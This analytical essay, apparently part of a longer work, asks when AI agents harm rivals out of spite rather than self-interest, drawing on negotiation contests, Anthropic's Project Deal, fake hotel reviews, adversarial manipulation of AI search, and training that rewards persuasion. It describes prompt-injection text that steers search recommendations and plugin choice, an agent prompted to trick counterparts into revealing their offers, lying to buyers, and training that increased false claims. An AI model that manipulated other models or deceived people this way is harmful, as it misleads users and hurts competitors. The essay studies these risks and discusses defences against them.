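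People refuse much better offers than most of these. *Altruistic behavior pays, or the importance of fluctuations in evolutionary game theory* reports that proposers commonly offer half and that responders often refuse less than 30 per cent. Concern with relative payoff could explain these refusals only if people compared themselves with about two others, because the threshold is 33 per cent in a pool of three and 25 per cent in a pool of four. A sense of fairness seems a more likely explanation, and a language model may have learned to refuse low offers from human writing.

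### Ranking buyers and sellers separately

If a developer ranks buying agents only against other buying agents, and selling agents only against other selling agents, an agent gains nothing by refusing a deal in order to hurt its counterparty. A buyer that turns down an offer of 5 falls 5 points further behind the other buyers. The seller loses 95, but the two aren't ranked against each other. The split tournament works for the same reason.

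This protection disappears if one model plays both roles and the developer adds up its scores. The seller's loss then counts against a rival model, and the threshold of 100/*N* applies again.

Separate rankings also don't stop a seller from harming another seller through a buyer they share, for example by demanding exclusivity. Suppose a café buys coffee from one agent and pastries from another, and each seller makes $10. The café gains $3 from buying the pastries. The coffee seller then offers the café a $4 discount if it stops buying them.

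| | Without the condition | With the condition |
|---|---|---|
| **Coffee seller's profit** | $10 | $6 |
| **Pastry seller's profit** | $10 | $0 |
| **Café's gain from the change** | – | $1 |

The coffee seller has paid $4 to cost the pastry seller $10. It sells no more coffee than before, so this is spite. It improves the coffee seller's relative payoff in a group of two or three sellers, but not in a larger one. (If both agents sold coffee, the condition would probably win extra sales and be selfish.)

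The coffee seller may give up less by lying to the buyer. It could say that the pastries had made a customer ill, and it loses nothing if the café believes the story and never finds out. Like an unfairly low mark in peer grading, the lie can then leave the seller better off than its competitors in a group of any size. Such lies are harder to catch in private negotiations than the false health warnings that researchers planted in Magentic Marketplace, because the pastry seller can't see the claim and answer it. A buyer's agent could guard against this by asking the accused seller before acting on the story.

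### Refusing to gain a reputation

An agent with no rivals can profit from refusing a deal if others hear about it. Suppose an agent meets ten proposers in turn, and each plans to offer it 10 out of 100. If it accepts every offer, it earns 100. If it refuses only the first and nobody finds out, it earns 90. But if the other nine hear that it refuses low offers and offer it 30 instead, it earns 270.

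The first refusal looks exactly like spite at the time, because both sides lose. But it is selfish, because the agent gains in absolute payoff over the whole series. The agent recovers its loss if the nine later offers rise by an average of just over 1 point. The size of the pool makes no difference, because the refusal is one of the commitment devices that Macé and colleagues describe.

A reputation may also belong to a model rather than to a single agent. If one copy of a model loses a deal by refusing a poor offer, and sellers learn that buyers running on that model refuse such offers, every copy then gets better offers.

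A researcher could distinguish spiteful refusals from those meant to build a reputation by keeping some refusals secret. An agent that wants a reputation has no reason to refuse when nobody will hear about it, while a spiteful agent has just as much reason as it would in public. An agent might still refuse out of habit, so a secret refusal isn't proof of spite.

The agent's own offers when it proposes are another clue. *Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness* describes an earlier model that sorted players into four types.

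| | Accepts any offer | Refuses low offers |
|---|---|---|
| **Offers little** | Selfish | Spiteful |
| **Offers a fair share** | Altruistic | Fair |

An observer who sees only the refusals can't tell the fair player from the spiteful one. Calling an agent with a reputation "spiteful" may also be a mistake, because a tough bargainer makes low offers and refuses low offers from others to increase its own earnings. *Stochastic ultimatum game* (2026) lists small populations as favouring spite and reputation as favouring fairness, based on earlier research, which fits the two calculations above.

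### The MIT competition

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at MIT between many styles of bargaining. The 278 participants wrote prompts for negotiating agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In the preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over a used table. Participants then saw their results, revised their prompts, and submitted 197 agents for the final.

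The final had three exercises, in which agents negotiated the price of a chair, the terms of a flat rental and the terms of a job. In each exercise, an agent met every other agent twice, once in each role, and so negotiated 392 times. The two rounds together produced 180,098 negotiations.

The organisers scored the agents on four things:

- the value an agent claimed for itself
- the total value the two sides created, in the exercises with several issues to trade off
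- the impression it left on its counterpart, which filled in a questionnaire afterwards
- the number of messages it took to reach a deal.

An agent that made no deal over the chair scored zero for value claimed. In the other two exercises it got 500 points out of a possible 3,500.

Every counterparty was therefore also a rival, and because participants revised their prompts between rounds, the results affected which behaviour survived. But with 197 agents competing, spite could hardly benefit an agent. On value claimed, refusing a deal over the chair would improve an agent's standing against the average only if the agent had been offered less than about 0.5 per cent of the benefit. In the other exercises, a refusal could lower a rival's score by at most 3,000 points, so it would improve the refuser's standing only if it lowered the refuser's own score by no more than about 15.

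Targeting the leader wouldn't have worked either, because agents couldn't see each other's nicknames. Even if an agent had recognised the leader and refused to deal with it, that would have spoiled only 2 of the leader's 392 negotiations in each exercise.

Vaccaro and colleagues had another model rate each prompt for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness). Warm agents reached more deals and left a better impression. In the exercises with several issues, they also earned more points overall, although they earned less than colder agents in the deals they reached. Dominant agents earned more in the deals they reached but created less value with their counterparts.

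Accounts differ on whether a hard negotiating style prevented deals. Vaccaro and colleagues found that dominance had no significant effect on the chance of agreement, while Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, reports that aggressive agents were more likely to reach an impasse. Both may be right if coldness, rather than assertiveness, drove counterparts away.

Four of the agents show how the styles fared. Some details come from MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

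| Agent | What its prompt told it to do | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| NegoMate | Analyse its goals, limits and counterpart at length before starting | Won overall, with deals in 81% of its negotiations; beat about 93% of agents on value claimed |
| Therapist 2.0 | Build rapport, then use what it learned to get as much as possible | Did well on deals, value claimed and impression |
| Inject+Voss | Trick the counterpart into listing its planned offers, including its best | Among the best on value claimed; in the bottom 12% on impression |
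| The Art of the Deal | Use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness | Claimed little, because counterparts kept walking away |

The competition's scoring favoured warm agents, because an agent's rank depended partly on how much value it created with its counterpart and partly on how the counterpart felt. A contest scored only on value claimed would be a harder test of warmth, and Inject+Voss might have won it.

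The agents that walked away from The Art of the Deal may have acted out of spite, or they may have turned down offers worse than their alternatives. In the chair exercise, each agent knew the price it could get at a used furniture shop. A researcher could therefore use the transcripts, which Vaccaro and colleagues promised to publish, to count how often agents refused an offer that beat the shop's price. Reputation couldn't explain those refusals, because each negotiation was a single encounter, so the remaining explanations would be spite, mistakes and obedience to the prompt.

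Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. Refusing a deal would reduce its own payoff too much.

### Agents bargaining for people

When people send AI agents to bargain for them, one side may have a better model than the other. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) tested the effect of this in simulated consumer purchases. It compared negotiations between equally capable agents with negotiations in which either the buyer or the seller had a weaker model. Buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 per cent more, according to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*.

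The extra 2 per cent went to the seller, so this is selfish harm. A difference in price can't show whether either agent would have given up money to make the other lose. Some agents had nearly the opposite fault and agreed to deals they should have refused. Stanford HAI describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent paid $900.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tried the same comparison with real people and real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each employee got a $100 budget and an agent, and the agents then traded on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone. In the version that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

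The company ran four versions of the market at once. Everyone had Claude Opus 4.5 in two of them. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Number of deals completed | 2.07 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Fairness of deals (4 means fair to both sides) | 4.05 with Opus, 4.06 with Haiku |

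These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Yet people represented by Haiku didn't seem to notice that they were worse off. Of the 28 participants who were represented by each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

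Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether items sold or for how much, after allowing for the higher asking prices those sellers had set. The agents weren't simply ignoring their instructions, since one that was told to haggle as a dejected cowboy did so.

Most of the measured harm in Project Deal was a transfer of money from one side to the other. Failed negotiations are more relevant to spite because they can hurt both sides. Anthropic reports that Haiku's users completed fewer deals, but not how much the people they could have traded with lost. It had asked people beforehand what they would pay and accept, so it could look for failed negotiations in which the buyer would have paid more than the seller's minimum. The agents' messages in those cases might show whether one agent refused a good offer or neither made one.

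Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive, and it didn't rank the participants. But a company that used such a market to choose between two models would create a strong incentive for spite. With equal numbers of each, as in the earlier example where half the agents were copies of one model, an agent would help its model by harming the other model's agents whenever the harm exceeded its own loss. An Opus agent that recognised a Haiku agent could help its model by refusing any deal that gave it less than half the benefit, as if there were only two agents in the market instead of 69. Hiding each agent's model from its counterparties would make this harder.

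A stronger model doesn't always get its user a better deal. In simulated supply-chain negotiations, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini's deals gave the buyer more profit than GPT-5.2's when the product had a high retail price, because GPT-5.2 left more for the seller. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four models with human negotiators and found that better models didn't bargain better. It also found that the models stuck to extreme positions regardless of their leverage.

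An agent can also do well without being agreeable. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical agents in multiplayer trading games. The statistical agents gained the most, even though other players often rejected their aggressive offers. Rejection may have hurt them less than it hurt The Art of the Deal because they could keep trading, whereas an MIT negotiation was over once a counterpart walked away.

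A refusal can also delay a deal without ending the talks, which hurts both sides less. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* varied how patient each side was, with a discount factor of 0.9 for the patient side and 0.4 for the impatient side. This normally means that each round of delay reduces a deal to 90 per cent of its value for the patient side and 40 per cent for the impatient side. With the high retail price, buyers got 75.5 per cent of the benefit when they were the patient side and 37.4 per cent when the sellers were.

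Patience usually helps a negotiator because the other side gives in, so the delay is selfish rather than spiteful. But suppose a patient buyer and an impatient seller are about to get 50 each, and the buyer stalls for a round without winning any concession. The buyer loses 5 and the seller loses 30. If a developer compares both with the average of the same pool, stalling improves the buyer's relative payoff when the pool has six or fewer agents. Refusing the deal wouldn't improve it in any of those pools, because both sides would lose 50.

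## Content competing for readers and for AI search

Writers rarely deal with one another, so they can rarely hurt one another directly, as an agent does when it refuses a deal. A post, a product page or a review can affect another writer's success only through the people who read it or the software that decides what they see. AI systems now write a growing share of this material and read some of it on people's behalf.

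Readers have limited time, so a traveller might look at only three hotels before booking one. If an AI agent improves its hotel's page and moves it from fourth place to third, another hotel drops off the traveller's list. The agent has hurt a rival by writing something people prefer. This is ordinary selfish harm, because its own hotel gets more bookings.

The agent could also lower the third-place hotel's ranking without changing its own page, for example by posting a false review or publishing text meant to mislead the ranking software. AI systems can also affect rivals through training data. Developers train models on web pages and sometimes on other models' answers, so what one system writes today can change how well a rival's model performs months later.

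### False reviews on an open website and a closed one

Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, studied false reviews by people, not AI systems. They compared a website where anyone could attack a competitor's rating with one where doing so was expensive.

In 2011, anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night at the hotel through its website in the previous six months. An owner who wanted to attack the hotel next door on Expedia therefore had to pay for a room there with a credit card, and most of the money would presumably have gone to the competitor.

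TripAdvisor's reviewers gave hotels an average of 3.52 stars, against 3.95 on Expedia. That gap could arise because the websites attract different people, so Mayzlin and colleagues tested whether it was wider for hotels with a competitor within half a kilometre. They used 2,931 hotels in medium-sized American cities, with about 350,000 reviews on TripAdvisor and 124,000 on Expedia.

Here is how the comparison works, with invented figures.

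| | Bad reviews on TripAdvisor | Bad reviews on Expedia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hotel with no neighbour** | 24% | 15% | 9 points |
| **Hotel with a neighbour** | 27% | 16% | 11 points |

Harsher reviewers on TripAdvisor would lower both hotels' ratings there, and poor service at the second hotel would lower its ratings on both websites. Neither would explain the extra two points, but false reviews by the neighbour would.

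The real figure was 1.9 percentage points, counting reviews with one or two stars as bad. It depended heavily on who the neighbour was.

| Type of hotel nearby | Extra bad reviews on TripAdvisor, compared with having no neighbour |
|---|---|
| Independent, with a small owner | 4.7 points |
| Part of a chain, with a small owner | 3.0 points |
| Part of a chain, with a large owner | 0.4 points |

The average hotel had 120 reviews on TripAdvisor, so 4.7 points means about six extra bad ones.

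Small owners have more reason to cheat because they have less to lose if caught. A false review helps only the hotel next door, however many others its owner has, but getting caught can damage all of the owner's hotels. After it emerged that an executive at the Clare Inn in Ireland had solicited good reviews, TripAdvisor posted a warning about the hotel and removed reviews of other hotels in the same group. A developer whose model writes for thousands of businesses is in much the same position as a large owner, since it could lose customers everywhere if one fake were exposed.

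### How many false reviews pay

Mayzlin and colleagues back this up with a simple model of two competing hotels. The effort *e* that a hotel puts into false reviews of its competitor is

$$e = \frac{p}{2\gamma t},$$

where *p* is its price, γ is the damage it suffers if caught, and *t* measures how hard it is to lure customers away from the hotel that suits them best. Each extra unit of effort wins over 1/(2*t*) of the customers, who are worth *p* each. The hotel stops when the next unit would cost as much as it brings in, and doubling the damage from getting caught halves the effort.

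A hotel in this model cares only about its own profit, so the harm it does to its competitor is selfish. If its owner cared only about its profit lead over that one competitor, each customer it took would count twice, once as its own gain and once as the competitor's loss. If both hotels charged the same price, the owner's hotel would then put in twice as much effort. The second half of that effort would be spiteful, because it would cost the hotel more than it earned. If the owner instead compared the hotel with the average of nine others, effort would rise by only a ninth.

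Customers in the model know how much faking to expect and discount ratings accordingly, so false reviews don't win any customers in the end. But a hotel that stopped faking reviews would look worse than it is, because customers would still discount its rating. Both hotels therefore keep paying for false reviews.

The model assumes that each false review costs more than the one before, partly because it must sound different from all the earlier ones. A language model can easily vary its style, so this difficulty probably matters less now than it did in 2011, but the risk of getting caught remains.

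### Limits of the hotel evidence

Mayzlin and colleagues inferred from a pattern that hotels were writing false reviews, but didn't observe any hotel doing so. They can estimate how many more false reviews some hotels receive than others, but not the total number. They also had no data on bookings, so they don't know how much money the targeted hotels lost.

The basic estimate of 1.9 points is barely statistically significant. It fell to 1.2 points, and was no longer significant, when the researchers did not adjust for differences such as hotels' age and class. They find this reassuring, because if such differences explained the result, adjusting for them should have lowered the estimate instead of raising it. Replacing Expedia with Orbitz, another booking website, gave similar results, though some were smaller.

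One check gave weaker support. Hotels with neighbours didn't have a larger share of reviews from accounts used only once, although opening a new account for a single review is an obvious way to fake one. TripAdvisor may have removed some of these reviews, or careful cheats may have avoided such an obvious method.

The results fit selfish harm better than spite, because two hotels on the same street compete for the same guests. By contrast, Mayzlin and colleagues point out that two books on one subject may help each other's sales. An author who posted a false review of the other book might then lose sales too. This spiteful act would make sense only if the author cared more about overtaking the other book on a bestseller list than about selling copies.

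### Pages that mislead an AI search engine

In ordinary web search, the owner of a page has few ways to push a competitor's page down. AI search adds another, because a language model reads text from several pages together before it recommends anything, so text on one page can change how the model treats the others.

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) tested this on two AI search services, Bing Copilot and Perplexity. They put 50 pages for made-up cameras, books and news outlets on their own website, added manipulative text to some of them, and asked the services for recommendations.

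In one test, Bing always recommended both of two similar cameras when there was no manipulation. When one camera's page contained manipulative text, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. It had already been recommended every time, so its advantage came entirely from the other camera's loss. The other camera's recommendation rate must have fallen from 100 per cent to 40 per cent or less.

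That was spiteful if we measure payoff by the number of recommendations, because the manipulative page gained none and its owner wasted effort writing the text. If we measure payoff by sales, the act was probably selfish, because a shopper who hears about only one camera is more likely to buy it.

The made-up cameras also competed with real ones from companies such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended the made-up cameras 34.0 per cent of the time without manipulation and 59.4 per cent with it. Nestaas and colleagues give only a single figure for the real cameras, 57.9 per cent, so we can tell how much the manipulative pages gained but not how much their competitors lost.

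Manipulation also affected which plugins chatbots chose. Plugins are outside services a chatbot can use, for example to fetch news. Chatbots were up to 7.2 times as likely to choose a plugin with a manipulative description as a comparable one. In some cases, the selection rate rose from zero to over 90 per cent.

Manipulative text can benefit a page other than the one it appears on. In another test, text on a separate page was designed to make Bing cite one made-up newspaper and ignore all the others. This worked at most 25 per cent of the time, but in 80 per cent of the successful cases Bing didn't mention the page responsible. A newspaper that lost readers this way would struggle to find out who had attacked it, and so couldn't easily retaliate.

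### Why everyone might do it

Nestaas and colleagues then had four products compete and varied how many of their pages contained manipulative text. The owner of an honest page did better by adding manipulative text, no matter how many competitors had already done so. But when several did it, they all received fewer recommendations than when nobody did. Claude 3 Opus, one of the models Perplexity offered, often refused to recommend anything after reading several manipulative pages.

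This resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the invented example below, two shops compete for 100 searches, and each cell gives the number of recommendations for shop A, then shop B.

| | B is honest | B manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| **A is honest** | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| **A manipulates** | 80, 20 | 30, 30 |

A and B each get more recommendations by manipulating, whatever the other does. If both manipulate, each gets 30 recommendations instead of 50, and the model recommends nothing in the other 40 searches.

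Manipulation here is selfish because it raises the shop's own total. A truce, like the vending cartels, would raise both shops' totals but leave their relative payoffs unchanged.

A search engine's refusal to recommend any shop can also reward spite. A shop that expects less than an equal share of recommendations might prefer that nobody gets any, because that would improve its relative payoff, as in the ultimatum game. The experiment shows that refusals happen, but not that any seller would seek one.

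These results come from systems that companies offered in 2024. The researchers mostly asked the search engines to look at a website of their own, which ordinary users wouldn't do. A real manipulator would first need to get their page into the top search results. The researchers also ran one ordinary search, for their own research group, after adding a manipulative note to the group's GitHub page. Both search engines often failed to cite the group's main website, although it was the top result.

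### Defending AI search

Developers can train models to treat a web page's text as information, not instructions. This helps against text that tells the model what to do, but a page can also mislead a model with false or exaggerated claims. In the plugin tests, Nestaas and colleagues found that wild claims about a plugin or its competitors worked without any instructions to the model. To detect such claims, the search engine may have to check whether they are true.

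A search engine could also show users which text led to each recommendation, so that they could spot dubious reasons. But many users wouldn't read the explanations, and manipulators would learn from them what works.

Another proposed defence gives different pages to separate copies of the model and then combines their answers, which limits the influence of any single page. It suits factual questions, where the copies can vote, but Nestaas and colleagues doubt that it would work when the model has to choose between products. The defence might be adapted by having the model score each product without seeing the other products' pages. A seller could then use its page to exaggerate its own product's virtues, but not to lower a rival's score. However, the model could no longer compare products side by side, and a false review elsewhere could still harm a rival.

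Partial defences may not change sellers' incentives much. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) models manipulation as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma among sellers. In the model, attacks cost money, sometimes fail and make the market worse for everyone. Even so, limiting how often they succeed did little to discourage them. One likely reason is that an attack can be cheap compared with the prize. If an attack costs $1 and success is worth $100, cutting the success rate from 80 to 20 per cent still leaves an average profit of $19. The paper suggests rewarding sellers for a long record of honesty and making repeated manipulation increasingly expensive.

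Microsoft, which runs Bing, acknowledged the problem in 2024 and began building further protections. Some later models also resist manipulation better, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Magentic Marketplace. The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to how often such an attack would work today, but they show that one seller's text can harm another seller through AI search.

### Training models to win over an audience

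In the search experiments, researchers wrote the manipulative text themselves. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what models learn to write when training rewards them for winning an audience.

The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell electronics, campaign for political candidates and write social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or story. Twenty simulated readers, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, commented on the messages and chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model to write more like the winner. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

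Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false claims against the original product descriptions, biographies and articles. The table gives the results for the second version.

| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | Messages with false claims before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
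| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. One trained model invented a silicone case for a watch. Another raised the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The campaign messages also contained more populist rhetoric, and the social media posts contained more encouragement of unsafe behaviour.

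El and Zou summarise their results in a more dramatic way:

- sales rose by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14.0 per cent
- vote share rose by 4.9 per cent and disinformation by 22.3 per cent
- engagement rose by 7.5 per cent and disinformation by 188.6 per cent.

The percentages for deception are relative increases, so a small change from a low starting point can look large. The 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing is the change from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent in the table, or about three more messages in a thousand. The results of repeated checks on the untrained model's messages varied by more than that. The near-tripling of false claims in Qwen's social media posts is much more convincing, because every check gave almost the same result.

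The first two pairs also combine results from different training runs. In the run that raised sales by 6.3 per cent, deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7 per cent. In the run with 22.3 per cent more election disinformation, the gain in vote share was 2.4 per cent, not 4.9.

A test with real people supports the claim that training made the messages more persuasive. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent. This result doesn't show that false claims caused the preference.

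El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The models again learned to win, on average by similar or larger margins. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric increased by almost a fifth on average, but disinformation in the campaign messages didn't change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Competing for an audience can therefore make models more persuasive without making them more deceptive.

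Real audiences might also punish lies more than simulated audiences do. A customer who buys a silicone case and receives a plastic one can ask for a refund or leave a bad review, but the simulated readers saw only the messages.

Other research suggests that the goal of training matters. *Evolving Deception* (2026) found that agents that improved themselves only to win competitions drifted towards deception. Honest strategies could also win, but needed more forceful rhetoric. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that one model deceived in 21 per cent of cases before further training. The rate was 23 to 25 per cent after training for business goals and 17 to 18 per cent after training for honesty. These experiments differ too much from El and Zou's to count as replications.

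### Why deceiving an audience isn't spite

The comparison in *Moloch's Bargain* is strong, because the model learns only from the winning message. But a false claim harms the reader, who isn't a competitor. The losing message is worse off only because readers prefer the other one. Lying also doesn't disadvantage the winner in this setting if it helps to attract readers, so the harm is selfish.

The two messages couldn't easily attack each other because both advertised the same product, promoted the same candidate or described the same story. When a campaign message attacked "the radical progressive left", its target wasn't part of the comparison.

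A more realistic election, in which people can choose not to vote, could reward spite. Suppose one candidate expects 1,000 votes and her opponent expects 1,010. She can run an attack so unpleasant that 20 of her own supporters and 50 of her opponent's stay at home. She then wins by 980 votes to 960. The attack lowers her own vote total, but only first place counts. The simulated readers in El and Zou's experiment had to choose one of two messages, so the experiment could not have detected that an attack put people off both.

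Researchers could test for this by training models to campaign for opposing candidates and allowing the simulated voters to abstain. They could reward some models for the number of votes they get and others for winning. If only the models rewarded for winning learned attacks that reduced both candidates' votes, the likely cause would be that their reward depended on how their votes compared with their opponent's.

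### Text that trains a rival's model

One system's writing can also end up in a rival's training data. In *distillation*, a developer trains a model on another, usually stronger, model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three other developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Fortune (2026), they allegedly concentrated on complex reasoning, programming and tool use. Such copying helps a rival, so a developer has a reason to make its model's answers less useful for training. There is little public evidence that developers do this. The code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, refers to an anti-distillation measure involving fake tools, but the part that runs on users' computers doesn't show what the measure does.

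A developer could make its model's answers slightly worse for its own customers in order to spoil them as training data for a rival. This would be selfish if keeping its lead later made up for the developer's loss, and spiteful if it didn't. Either way, the developer would be the one deciding to alter the answers. The rival would be harmed only after it had collected the answers, trained on them and released a new model. By then, the first model's training would usually be over, so that training couldn't have rewarded the model for the rival's loss. As with vote rigging, any success would favour a company policy and not a spiteful model.
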